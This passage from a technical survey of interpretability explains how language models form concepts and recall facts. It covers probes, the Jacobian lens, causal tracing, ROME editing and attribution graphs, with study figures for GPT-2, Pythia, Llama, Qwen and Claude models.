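| Negation | 81.4% | 95.8% |
| Causation | 84.1% | 96.4% |
| Certainty | 89.5% | 96.4% |
| Threat severity | 91.1% | 96.2% |

By this criterion, most of these concepts finish forming in the late layers. Even negation, which had the earliest main peak in GPT-2 XL, settles at a median depth of 96 per cent. But the method pushes the figures towards the end of the network. The deepest region always ends at the last layer, so a concept with only one region settles there by definition. The passages also affect what the rows for moral valence and causation mean, because human raters found that many of the supposedly neutral passages expressed the opposite of the concept rather than its absence.

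The choice of region reverses the apparent effect of model size. Henry compared the average settling depth in the smallest and largest Pythia models in four ways.

| Region used to date the concept | Pythia 70M | Pythia 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Shallowest | 62.7% | 41.2% |
| Average of all regions | 73.0% | 68.1% |
| Highest-scoring | 72.5% | 87.4% |
| Deepest | 83.3% | 97.2% |

Concepts settle earlier in the larger model by the first two measures and later by the other two. Henry concludes that the trend comes from the convention and is not evidence about the models.

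The settling layer doesn't seem to be a special point in the computation either. Henry removed a concept's direction from the stream and measured how well the last layer still separated the two groups. Removing it at the settling layers did more damage than removing it at the peaks in 69 per cent of cases, but more than removing it at other layers of matching depth in only 53 per cent, which is close to chance. The direction itself does matter. Removing it cut the separation by 66 per cent on average, compared with less than 0.1 per cent for a random direction. But this effect is partly guaranteed, because he defines the direction by the separation that he then measures.

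### The Jacobian lens

A probe can find only the concepts that a researcher thought to test for. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Anthropic, July 2026) instead uses a Jacobian lens to look for any word that the model is disposed to output. The lens measures how a small change to the residual stream at an intermediate layer would change the model's later output on average.

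A Jacobian is a matrix of derivatives. In this case, each entry gives the rate at which one entry of the final stream changes when one entry of the stream at layer l changes. The researchers compute these derivatives by backpropagation for 1,000 prompts and average them:

J_l = average of ∂h_(L,t′) / ∂h_(l,t)

The average runs over the prompts, over every position t in each prompt, and over t itself and every later position t′. The lens then applies the model's usual final step:

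JacobianLens(h_l) = softmax(W_U · Norm(J_l · h_l))

The Jacobian lens would be the same as the logit lens if J_l were the identity matrix. Anthropic researchers found that when a prompt requires an unspoken intermediate step, the tuned lens, by contrast, tends to show the final answer instead of that step. Because the Jacobian lens averages over many contexts and later positions, it can also pick up words that the model might output in another context but isn't about to output now.

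The lens readings come mainly from Claude Sonnet 4.5. In roughly the first third of the network, they are noisy and mostly uninterpretable. After that, the lens begins to show concepts that appear in neither the prompt nor the output. In the last few layers, it shows the next token instead.

In one test, the model was told to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". At the fragment "ook" in "crookedly", the middle layers gave words like "fruit" and "thinking", and "orange" ranked first over a range of layers. The final layers gave "edly", the fragment the model had to write next.

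The results of a calculation can appear in the order the model needs them. For "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7", the lens showed none of the results in the first third of Claude Opus 4.5's layers. The first intermediate result, 21, reached the top rank at around 71 per cent depth, and 42 did so about 8 percentage points deeper. The answer, 49, ranked first only in the final layers. Activation patching showed that these numbers affected the computation at the same depths.

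Readable concepts may appear late partly because of the lens. Busigin and Pinter found that Llama 2 7B, a different and much smaller model, assembles most of a split word by layer 6 of 32 at the latest, well within the first third. The effect of an early activation depends on which later attention heads read it, and this varies with context, so averaging over contexts could obscure the effect of a concept that is already in the residual stream.

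### Replacing one concept with another

The Jacobian lens assigns each vocabulary token a direction in the residual stream, given by a row of W_U · J_l. To test whether the model uses the concepts the lens shows, the researchers swapped the stream's components along two of these directions and left the rest of the stream unchanged.

For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts with a similar unstated step, this kind of swap made the matching answer rank first in 54 per cent of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

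The direction for "spider" might contain a trace of the answer 8. To check this, the researchers also swapped the answers directly and compared the depths at which each swap worked. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17 per cent earlier, which suggests that the model uses the concept before it computes the answer.

The same swap can also change the answers to different questions. Replacing "France" with "China" changed what the model gave as the country's capital, language and continent. In a larger test with countries, months, animals and number words, the swap put the expected answer first in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled its strength. It worked best for countries and worst for number words. Most failures occurred where the original concept had been weak in the lens, so the model may have represented it in a way that the lens doesn't capture.

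In another experiment, the researchers built a direction for each unspoken concept without using the lens, by averaging the stream over prompts that implied the concept. They then split that direction into a part that a few of the lens's token directions can reproduce and a remainder. The first part held only about 10 to 15 per cent of the direction's variance, but swapping it changed the answer in 61 per cent of 90 prompts. Swapping the remainder changed the answer in 28 per cent, and in only 6 per cent when the researchers kept the lens's readings fixed. Most of what a probe detects about a concept may therefore have little influence on this kind of reasoning.

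A concept can also matter without appearing in the lens. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a passage with lines of a fixed width, it broke the lines in about the right places, but no character counts appeared in the lens. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers did appear, and swapping them changed the answer. The same swap left the line breaks unchanged. This suggests that the model doesn't use these directions to place line breaks, but the lens can't show whether it tracks line length in some other form.

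The lens is built to select directions that affect the output, so changing them is expected to alter the output. The tests with unspoken steps are better evidence because they change a concept and check for an effect on a different word. They don't show that the lens finds all or even most such concepts. It has one direction per vocabulary token, so it can easily miss a concept that takes several tokens to name.

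People disagree about how well the lens works outside Anthropic's models. The informal LessWrong test got mostly filler words, but it doesn't refute the main findings because it used GPT-2, which is far smaller than the Claude models and may not form the same kind of intermediate concepts. Outside researchers can't repeat the swaps on Claude because Anthropic hasn't released the weights.

### English words on the way to other languages

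Researchers can also separate a concept from the word that expresses it by studying multilingual models. *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler et al., 2024) applied the logit lens to Llama 2 models as they processed other languages. English words for the coming concept became readable in the middle layers, before words in the output language replaced them. *Multilinguality of Large Language Models From a Structural Perspective* (Sakajo, Sakai et al., 2026) describes this finding as a bias of the model's latent concepts towards English.

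That claim is weaker than the popular one that such models think in English. A lens can only output tokens from the vocabulary. If the stream held a concept of largeness that belonged to no language, the lens would still output a token, and in a model trained mostly on English the closest one would probably be "big". The bias also seems to depend on the training data. According to Sakajo and colleagues, Zhong and colleagues (2025) found that models trained on a balance of several languages rely on those languages instead.

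*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* shows that directions with English labels can affect the output even when the model answers in Chinese. When the researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 in Chinese for the opposite of "small", the English words "big" and "bigger" appeared in the middle layers, along with the Chinese answer and the word "Chinese". When they replaced "big" and "bigger" with "long" and "longer", the model answered with the Chinese word for "long".

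The researchers suggest that the model in some sense thinks in English and tracks the output language separately. The result supports the second claim better than the first. The direction that the lens labels "big" clearly helped produce the Chinese answer, but the English label comes from the lens, and the same direction may represent the concept in every language.

Another experiment shows that the name of a language can be readable without controlling the language the model writes in. The researchers put a Spanish passage in the prompt and swapped "Spanish" for "French" at the positions of the question. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but it still continued the passage in Spanish when asked to. Attention could still read the passage, which may be enough to keep the model writing in Spanish.

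Sakajo and colleagues looked for shared concepts by averaging the stream over each sentence and comparing the averages for its translations, without translating the stream into words. In the middle layers of Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 8B, the cosine similarity between English and each of the seven other languages was close to 0.9. This included Jinghpaw, a language of Myanmar and its neighbours, which both models translate very poorly. On BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with a reference translation, they scored 1.2 and 3.6 for Jinghpaw, against 35 and 37 for German. High similarity therefore doesn't show that a model has formed the same concept in both languages. A few dimensions with very large values, like those that Belrose and colleagues found in Pythia, could make almost any two averages similar.

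They also linked the tokens of each sentence into a tree based on how close their vectors were, to capture relations between tokens that an average loses, and counted the edits needed to turn one language's tree into another's. In both multilingual models, the trees for German, Chinese, Japanese and Indonesian were closer to the English trees than were those for Jinghpaw and two other languages with little training data. Olmo 3 7B, which was trained mainly on English, did not show this division. Tokenization may account for part of the gap in the multilingual models. Tokenizers tend to split text in languages with little training data into more tokens, so the trees for these languages have more nodes and need more edits even if the model relates the words in the same way.

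## Tracing a fact from the subject to the answer

To complete "The Space Needle is in the city of", a language model has to connect the subject, the Space Needle, with the answer, "Seattle". It predicts the answer at "of", several tokens after the subject ends, so information about the subject has to move to that position. In the GPT-style models where researchers first traced this route, early and middle MLPs add facts about the subject at its last token, and later attention layers carry the relevant information to the last token of the prompt. Researchers have mostly found the same route in newer models, although early attention at the subject seems to matter more in some of them.

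### Restoring one clean state

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced causal tracing, a kind of activation patching that damages the subject instead of swapping it for another one. They ran the model three times on each prompt:

1. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt normally and the researchers record its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, with a standard deviation three times that of ordinary embeddings.
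3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but overwrite the residual stream at one position and one layer with its value from the clean run. The remaining layers then run as usual.

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gives figures for the Space Needle prompt in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers. The noise cut the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. The tokenizer splits "Needle" into "Need" and "le", so the last subject token is "le".

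The indirect effect of a state is the probability it recovers:

IE = P_restored(Seattle) − P_corrupted(Seattle)

If restoring the state at "le" in some layer raised the probability from 0.001 to 0.401, that state's indirect effect would be 0.4, or 40 percentage points. The total effect is the amount by which the noise lowered the probability, here 0.922.

Meng and colleagues averaged these effects over 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly. The noise lowered the average probability of the answer from 27.0 to 8.5 per cent, a total effect of 18.6 points after rounding. The largest average indirect effects, in percentage points and with layers numbered from zero, were as follows.

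| Restored activation | Last subject token | Last prompt token |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream, one layer | 8.7 (layer 15) | 18.6 (last layer) |
| MLP outputs, ten layers | 6.6 (around layer 17) | below 6.6 |
| Attention outputs, ten layers | 1.6 | about 8.0 (around layer 32) |

Restoring the state from which the model reads its prediction recovers the full 18.6 by definition. The 8.7 at the subject, about a third of the way through the network, was surprising. Restoring a single vector there recovers almost half of what the noise destroyed, even though the subject's other tokens are still noisy. The effects in the table can't be added together because they overlap: restoring the subject also improves what later attention layers can read from it.

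Restoring a single MLP or attention output had almost no effect, so the lower two rows give results for restoring the outputs of ten MLP or attention layers at once. These were layers 13 to 22 for the MLPs and layers 28 to 37 for attention, so neither figure can be attributed to a particular layer.

The best place also varies between facts. When Meng and colleagues chose the most effective MLP window for each prompt, the probability of the answer rose to an average of 23.6 per cent, compared with 15.0 per cent for the best fixed window. Some of that difference comes from picking the maximum each time, but individual traces also vary. The decisive token was "Windows" for the maker of Windows Media Player and "Mitsubishi" for the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric.

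### Disabling the MLPs after the restored state

When restoring a state from a low layer helps, the state might already contain the fact that the Space Needle is in Seattle, or it might only identify the Space Needle clearly enough for later MLPs to supply the fact.

To distinguish these, Meng and colleagues restored a single state but fixed every MLP output at that position to its value from the corrupted run, so the MLPs could not respond to the restored state. States from the lowest layers lost their effect, while states from higher layers kept most of theirs. When they fixed the attention outputs instead, they found no such change with depth.

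This is better evidence for the middle MLPs than the 6.6 in the table, since it doesn't require restoring ten layers at once. But a state restored at a low layer then receives the noisy outputs of many MLPs, while one restored higher up receives only a few, so interference alone could hurt restoration at low layers more. The attention version has the same imbalance and did not show the pattern, which counts against this explanation, but interference could still be the cause if the MLP outputs are larger than the attention outputs.

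From these results, Meng and colleagues proposed that each middle-layer MLP takes in a representation of the subject and outputs memorised facts about that subject. The facts accumulate over several layers, and attention in the higher layers copies them to the last token.

### Blocking attention between positions

Causal tracing finds states that can restore the answer, but it doesn't show when the information leaves the subject. To test this, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, blocked attention between chosen positions in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. They set the attention scores between those positions to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes the attention weights zero. For the Space Needle prompt, this would stop "of" from attending directly to "The Space Needle" in the chosen layers.

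They blocked nine consecutive layers at a time in GPT-2 XL, and five in GPT-J. Blocking the subject in the middle to upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60 per cent. Blocking the other earlier tokens, such as "is in the city", lowered it by 35 to 45 per cent, with the largest drops at earlier layers. These tokens still had their effect at earlier layers than the subject when a prompt put the relation first, so the order of the effects doesn't simply follow the order of the words.

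The last position therefore seems to collect the relation first ("a city that something is in") and then information about the subject. Some of the subject's information may reach it through other tokens. If "city" has already received information from "Needle", blocking the direct connection between "of" and "Needle" won't remove all of it. Geva and colleagues blocked the connection in several layers at once to reduce this leakage, but the method can't rule it out.

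They used the logit lens to examine the residual stream at the subject's last token. At layer 40 of GPT-2 XL, the top tokens for "Iron Man" included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". Over many subjects, they calculated the share of the top 50 tokens that also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, leaving out common words. This share approached 50 per cent in the upper layers, compared with 4.1 per cent for the average of the subject's token embeddings in GPT-2 XL.

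Setting the MLP writes at this position to zero in ten early layers reduced the share at layer 40 by about 88 per cent, while zeroing the attention writes instead reduced it by less than 30 per cent. The MLPs thus seem to add most of the facts about the subject, a process Geva and colleagues call enrichment.

The 88 per cent probably includes some general damage to the model. Zhang and Nanda (2023) note in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* that GPT-2's first MLP strongly affects the output whatever the task. Removing the earliest MLPs can therefore stop the model from recalling a fact even if those MLPs don't store it. This may also help explain why Geva and colleagues emphasise early MLPs while the causal traces peak at the middle ones.

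### Selecting the answer

The enriched subject representation contains many facts, but only one is needed to complete the prompt. To find where the model selects that fact, Geva and colleagues applied the unembedding to what each attention layer adds at the last position. In 68.2 per cent of the prompts for GPT-2 XL, the model's eventual answer ranked first in at least one layer. When they blocked attention to the subject, that figure fell to 30.2 per cent.

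In those cases, the answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's own residual stream. Attention must therefore have picked out the answer, or transformed what it read into the answer, rather than copied the subject's most prominent token. This step also depended on enrichment, because the rate fell by up to half when the researchers replaced the subject states that attention read with earlier versions.

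Some heads contain part of the fact in their weights. In 30.2 per cent of the successful selections in GPT-2 XL and 39.3 per cent in GPT-J, the researchers found a head whose weights alone map a token of the subject to the answer. In GPT-2 XL, these mappings were spread over 150 heads, mostly in layers 24 to 45. So the model probably doesn't store facts only in its MLPs, and a head can do more than move an answer that has already been formed.

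MLP updates at the last position ranked the answer first in 31.3 per cent of the prompts. In some of these prompts, an earlier attention layer had already ranked it first, but in the others no attention layer did. A late MLP may therefore reinforce an answer that attention has supplied, or help produce the answer.

### An answer from several partial contributions

In *Summing Up the Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) found that no component needs to select the answer on its own. They studied prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of" in Pythia-2.8B and calculated each component's direct effect at the last position. Because an attention head's output is a weighted sum over the positions it reads, they could split its direct effect into a part from the subject and a part from the relation.

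Some attention heads respond almost entirely to the subject and raise the scores of words associated with it, even when the prompt is about something else. In "Michael Jordan is from the country of", such a head raises the score of "basketball". Other heads respond mainly to the relation, here "is from the country of", and raise the scores of many countries regardless of the subject. Patching the main relation heads did not reduce performance on average, which supports the claim that their output doesn't depend on the subject. A third group responds to both and raises the score of the correct answer more than the scores of other members of its category.

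The MLPs at the last position often act like the relation heads. Together, they raise the scores of many possible answers of the right type, without raising the correct answer's score more than the others.

A made-up example for the Space Needle prompt shows how such contributions can work. It leaves out the heads that read both parts of the prompt.

| Token | Subject heads | Relation heads | MLPs | Total logit | Probability |
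|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 4.5 | 0.67 |
| London | 0 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 0.24 |
| tower | 2.5 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 | 0.09 |

The subject heads rank "tower" first, while the relation heads and the MLPs rank "London" first. "Seattle" gets the highest total score because it is the only token whose score all three raise.

Chughtai and colleagues suggest that adding up several simple contributions is easier for a model than computing the exact answer in one place. The small errors have little effect, because softmax gives a wrong answer little probability once the right one has a large enough lead.

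In their account, some attention heads can send the last position facts about the Space Needle while others promote cities as answers, and the MLPs there can then adjust the logits of the candidates. Attention therefore doesn't have to deliver a finished answer. In GPT-2 XL, the last quarter of the network begins at layer 36, near the end of the attention window that had the largest effect in the causal traces, so most of the late MLPs can act on information that attention has already delivered.

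There is still little evidence about what late MLPs do. Chughtai and colleagues added up the direct effects of all the MLPs at the last position, so their result doesn't separate the late ones from the rest. Their dataset was also small and hand-written, and they counted a prompt as correct if the answer was among the top ten tokens. The MLPs may favour a category on average, but the results of Geva and colleagues suggest that they favour the answer itself on some prompts.

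### When another subject replaces the noise

Random noise produces embeddings that no real text would, and the model may respond to them in ways it never does on ordinary prompts. Zhang and Nanda compared adding noise with swapping in a different subject, such as "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower". They used 145 pairs of factual prompts in GPT-2 XL and restored five adjacent MLPs at the last subject token.

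The effect peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, but the peak was barely visible with a swapped subject. The noise peak was two to five times as high across different window sizes, and measuring logits instead of probabilities did not remove the difference.

One possible reason is that a swap leaves the model with a strong competing answer. If "The Colosseum" replaces "The Space Needle", the MLPs outside the restored window still write facts about the Colosseum, and "Rome" competes with "Seattle". Noise may leave no competing answer of similar strength, so restoring a few MLPs can have a much larger effect. Under this explanation, the middle MLPs do contribute to the answer, but noise makes their share look larger than a swap with another real subject would.

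Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping, but they don't claim that the results with noise are illusory. On some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, swapping gave a more concentrated effect than noise did. They also looked for signs that noise disrupts the model, using a task where GPT-2 Small has to work out which of two people receives an object. One head in the first layer normally detects a repeated name in this task, but noise largely removed its attention pattern.

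The result also depends partly on how many layers the researchers restore together. Zhang and Nanda found that restoring several MLPs at once gives a more pronounced peak than restoring them one at a time and adding up the effects.

Meng and colleagues had found the same pattern with other kinds of strong noise, and with noise on the token after the subject. With much weaker noise, the total effect was too small to study. Because all these checks used noise, they couldn't reveal the difference that Zhang and Nanda found.

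### Why editing doesn't confirm the location

If a middle MLP stores the fact that the Space Needle is in Seattle, changing its weights should change the answer. Meng and colleagues tested this with Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which treats the MLP's second weight matrix, W, as a memory that maps a key vector to a value vector.

To move the Space Needle to Paris, they first obtain the key k by averaging the MLP's internal activations at "le" over several texts that end with "The Space Needle". Next they search for a value v that makes the model answer "Paris" when the MLP writes it at that position. Then they change the weights:

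W_new = W + Λ · (C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

The matrix C summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text, and including it keeps the changes to other outputs small. Multiplying W_new by k gives exactly v, so the edited MLP writes the new fact whenever it receives this key. On a standard editing test, the edited GPT-2 XL gave the new answer in 99.8 per cent of cases. The edits could also affect related text. For example, after the researchers changed the model's location for Liberty Island to Scotland, the model placed Loch Lomond near the island.

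Meng and colleagues took the success of these edits as support for their account of where facts are stored. Hase and colleagues checked whether edits work better at the layers where causal tracing locates a fact. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J and edited each one at nine layers. They scored each edit by how much it increased the probability of the new answer, as a share of the largest possible increase.

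At layer 6, ROME's default layer in GPT-J, the correlation between the tracing effect and the editing score was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variance in the score, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8 per cent. Many facts seemed to be located well outside the layers where editing usually works best.

ROME's high success rate limits what these figures can show. The average score was 99 per cent at layer 6 and above 96 per cent at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation for the tracing effect to predict. But Hase and colleagues got much the same result with other editing methods, other measures of success and GPT-2 XL. They also tried erasing or strengthening facts instead of replacing them. Across all these tests, tracing explained at most another 3.2 per cent of the variance.

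The positive link was clearest when the editing task closely resembled causal tracing, with researchers training the model to give the correct answer despite noise on the subject. Even then, tracing added only about 3 per cent, and always editing an early or middle MLP worked better than using tracing to choose the layer.

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit can override information from other layers. This is plausible because every layer adds its output to the same residual stream. If an edited MLP adds a strong signal for "Paris" at "le", attention can carry that signal to the last position even if other MLPs still write "Seattle". As Chughtai and colleagues note, Thibodeau (2022) similarly suggested that ROME may just introduce a "loud" fact. Edits at the last layer probably fail because no later attention layer can read what the MLP writes at the subject.

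A successful edit therefore shows that a layer can control the answer, but not that the layer normally supplies it. Hase and colleagues still think that causal tracing reveals where the model carries factual information during a run. Their result means that editing can't independently confirm that location, but it doesn't weaken the evidence from disabling MLPs and blocking attention.

### The same route in newer models

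Meng and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT-J and in the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, except that attention in the first layers at the last subject token had a more visible effect than in GPT-2 XL. They suggested that these models, which have fewer layers, need to gather the subject's name within one or two layers.

Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, traced facts in 17 models, including Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They used 100 correctly completed prompts per model. In the GPT and Llama models, restoring early MLPs had the clearest effect. In the Qwen models, restoring early attention also had a large effect, in some cases larger than that of restoring early MLPs. Each distilled model followed the pattern of the Qwen or Llama model it was built from.

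Choe and colleagues concluded that Qwen models store many of their facts in early attention layers, but their second test suggests otherwise. They restored the subject's state but kept either the attention output or the MLP output corrupted in the layers where its effect was most concentrated. The table gives the resulting loss of indirect effect.

| Model | Attention corrupted | MLP corrupted |
|---|---|---|
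| GPT-2 XL | 31.3% | 69.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10.8% | 89.4% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 8.3% | 83.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Qwen 1.5B | −0.1% | 83.6% |

By this measure, the MLPs matter far more in every model. Choe and colleagues argue that the test underestimates attention because information can bypass a single disrupted layer. They then zeroed the attention or MLP writes at the last subject token over five consecutive layers. Removing early attention in this way greatly reduced the number of subject-related words among the Qwen models' top predictions.

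Removing attention could do that damage even if attention doesn't store the facts. Busigin and Pinter's work on split words shows that early attention carries information from a word's earlier fragments to its last one. Without it, the position of "le" would lack information about "Space" and "Need", and the MLPs there would have no complete name to respond to. This would explain why removing attention does so much harm even in models whose MLPs are also essential. The patterns also don't follow model families perfectly. Llama 3.2 3B depended on early attention in the last test, while one of the DeepSeek models gave inconsistent results.

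*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) supports the more moderate reading. Masked diffusion models fill in hidden tokens rather than always writing left to right. Causal tracing on four models, some diffusion and some conventional, found the same two sites in all of them: the last subject token in the early to middle layers, mainly in the MLPs, and the answer position in the upper layers, mainly in attention. Qwen and Dream, a diffusion model that started from Qwen's weights, also showed a smaller contribution from early attention. The peak at the subject was weaker in the diffusion models, so recall seems to be more spread out in them.

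The input has to reach the early MLPs in a form they can use. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) compared questions that name an entity in text with questions that show it in an image. All the language models tested had an early site at the entity's tokens and a middle-to-late site at the last token, with both attention and MLPs active at each. Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B also used both sites for images. Three LLaVA-style models, which attach an image encoder to an existing language model, showed only the later site for images, although their underlying language models use early MLPs to recall the same kind of fact from text.

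Most of this evidence comes from short prompts with a single answer. *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (2025) extends causal tracing to questions with several correct answers, where the model must give a new one each time. There, the answer depends on the tokens of the previous answers as well as on the subject.

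## Tracing the answer feature by feature

Causal tracing can show that restoring the residual stream at the end of "The Space Needle" brings back the answer "Seattle", but it doesn't show which concepts in that stream matter. An attribution graph breaks the computation for a single prompt into features and estimates how strongly each one influences later features and the predicted token. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) developed the method at Anthropic on an 18-layer research model. Its companion study, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024. Early layers had many features that respond to particular words, middle layers had more abstract ones, and late layers had many that promote particular tokens.

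### Replacing the MLPs with features

A single MLP neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to name the concept it contributes. A transcoder replaces an MLP's neurons with a larger set of features. It learns to produce the MLP's output from its input with only a few features active at a time. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) introduced the use of transcoders to trace a computation through MLPs. Sparse autoencoders, a related tool, break activations into features but don't imitate the computation that produced those activations.

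Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), in which one feature can contribute to several MLPs. If x_l is the residual stream as the MLP in layer l reads it, the features at that layer have the activations

f_l = JumpReLU(E_l · x_l)

The matrix E_l computes a value for each feature, and JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero. The CLT then estimates the MLP's write by adding up contributions from the features at this layer and all earlier ones:

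m̂_l = D_(1→l) · f_1 + D_(2→l) · f_2 + … + D_(l→l) · f_l

Each feature reads the stream at one layer but has a separate output vector for the MLP at that layer and at each later layer. Training minimises the squared error of the estimates plus a penalty on active features. The largest CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, and an average of 235 were active at each token.

To see how much of the computation the features capture, the researchers replaced all the MLP outputs in the 18-layer model with the CLT's estimates. The top token stayed the same on 50 per cent of prompts. They tested only prompts that the original model answered correctly with less than 80 per cent confidence, so this figure leaves out the easiest predictions.

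Errors in one layer change the inputs to later features, so errors can build up across layers. When the researchers study a single prompt, they therefore add back the difference between each MLP's actual output and the CLT's estimate of it. They also fix the attention patterns (the weights that determine which positions each head reads from) and the normalisation divisors at their values from the original run. The resulting model reproduces the original logits exactly, but this isn't evidence that the features are right, because the corrections supply whatever the features miss.

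### Building the graph

The nodes of the graph are the active features at each position, the token embeddings, the error corrections and the output logits. An edge gives the amount that one node adds to another with no other feature in between. For a source feature s and a target t,

edge(s → t) = f_s · w_(s→t)

where f_s is the activation of the source and w_(s→t) adds up all the paths between them through the residual stream and the attention heads. Because the attention patterns and divisors are fixed, the edges into a feature add up to its value before the threshold. An edge into a logit resembles a direct effect, but it also includes what later attention heads carry forward.

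In this made-up example, a feature that promotes "Austin" becomes active when its inputs reach 4.0.

| Input | Contribution |
|---|---|
| "Texas" features | +3.0 |
| "Say a capital" features | +2.0 |
| "Dallas" features | +1.0 |
| Error nodes | +0.5 |
| Other features | −0.5 |
| Total | 6.0 |

The Texas features supply only half of the feature's input, but without them the total would be 3.0 and the feature would switch off. The 0.5 from the error nodes can't be traced further because error nodes have no inputs.

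Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the researchers prune the graph. They take the absolute value of each edge's weight, scale the weights into each node to sum to one, and collect them in a matrix A. The sum A + A² + A³ + … gives the influence of every node on every other over paths of all lengths. By default, they keep the nodes responsible for about 80 per cent of the influence on the output, which leaves roughly one in 10 nodes and one in 500 edges.

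Researchers then group features with similar roles by hand, because a single concept is often spread over many features. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completed twelve test prompts with "during", but no feature was active on all twelve.

### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completes with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. Features for the word "capital" activate "say a capital" features, which promote the names of capitals. Together, the Texas and "say a capital" features activate features that promote "Austin". The graph also contains a path from Dallas to "Austin" that bypasses Texas, which could reflect a memorised association between the two cities.

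The researchers checked these links in the original model by inhibiting one group of features at a time, setting each activation to a negative multiple of its usual value. Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas and "say Austin" features but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting the "capital" features weakened "say a capital" but left Texas largely unchanged. Inhibiting "say a capital" made the model give answers that weren't capitals.

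The researchers also replaced the Texas features with features for California, which they found by running the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". When they activated the California features on the original prompt and inhibited the Texas ones, the model answered "Sacramento". Other replacements worked too, although places that aren't US states needed stronger activation.

This is good evidence that the model uses an intermediate concept of the state, and the Jacobian lens swaps in newer Claude models support the same conclusion. But it doesn't show how much the shortcut normally contributes. "Dallas" was still in the prompt, so the shortcut presumably still favoured "Austin", and the injected features may have been strong enough to outweigh it.

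The same combination of paths appears in Gemma-2-2B, a smaller model. In a joint report on replications from August 2025, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues found Texas features that activated "say Austin" features, along with direct paths from Dallas to Austin. *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) compared graphs for the Dallas and Oakland prompts and several others. Early features, at layer 6.3 on average, carried over between cities at a rate of 64 per cent. Features that promote a specific answer came later, at layer 16.4 on average.

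The graphs also fit the finding of Chughtai and colleagues that some components supply facts about the subject while others promote the right kind of answer. The 18-layer model completed "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball". One path started from "plays" and "sport" and raised the logits of several sports. Another started from the name and activated features about basketball, which raised the logit of "basketball" and lowered that of "football". Suppressing either path affected the answer strongly but the other path less.

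### Opposites in three languages

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. All three graphs contained multilingual features for the idea of an opposite, for smallness and for largeness. Other features tracked the language of the prompt and activated features for the answer in that language, such as "big" in Chinese. Of the 27 features in the multilingual groups, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 remained in all three graphs after pruning. The model therefore uses many of the same features in all three languages, but relies on them to different degrees.

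The researchers could change each part of the task separately:

- Replacing the "opposite" features with "synonym" features from an English prompt produced a synonym in the language of the prompt.
- Replacing the smallness features with features for heat produced the opposite of "hot" in each language.
- Replacing the early features that track the language changed the language of the answer.

The synonym replacement needed six times the features' normal activation, but it began to work at about four times, and this threshold was similar across languages.

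To check whether this sharing extends beyond one word, the researchers compared the features active on paragraphs with those active on their translations, using unrelated paragraphs as a baseline. The overlap was greatest in the middle layers, while features near the beginning and end of the model were mostly specific to one language. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more features across languages than the smaller model did, especially between English and Chinese.

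English still had an advantage at the output. The multilingual "say large" features often raised the English words directly, while other languages relied more on features for a particular word in a particular language. So the middle of the network can represent largeness in a way that isn't specific to English, but the connections to the output make English the default. This may be why lenses show English words in the middle layers.

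However, the graph can't trace the central step from "opposite" to "large", because the "opposite" features seem to act by changing where attention heads read, and the method holds attention patterns fixed.

### Which MLP makes the final write

A CLT graph labels each feature with the layer it reads from, but the feature may affect the output through a much later MLP. Suppose a feature in a 30-layer model reads from layer 20 and adds 2.0 to the logit of "Austin". It might add 0.1 through the MLP in layer 20, 0.4 through the one in layer 25 and 1.5 through the one in layer 29. The graph shows a single edge of 2.0 from a layer-20 feature, even though three quarters of the effect comes through the MLP in layer 29.

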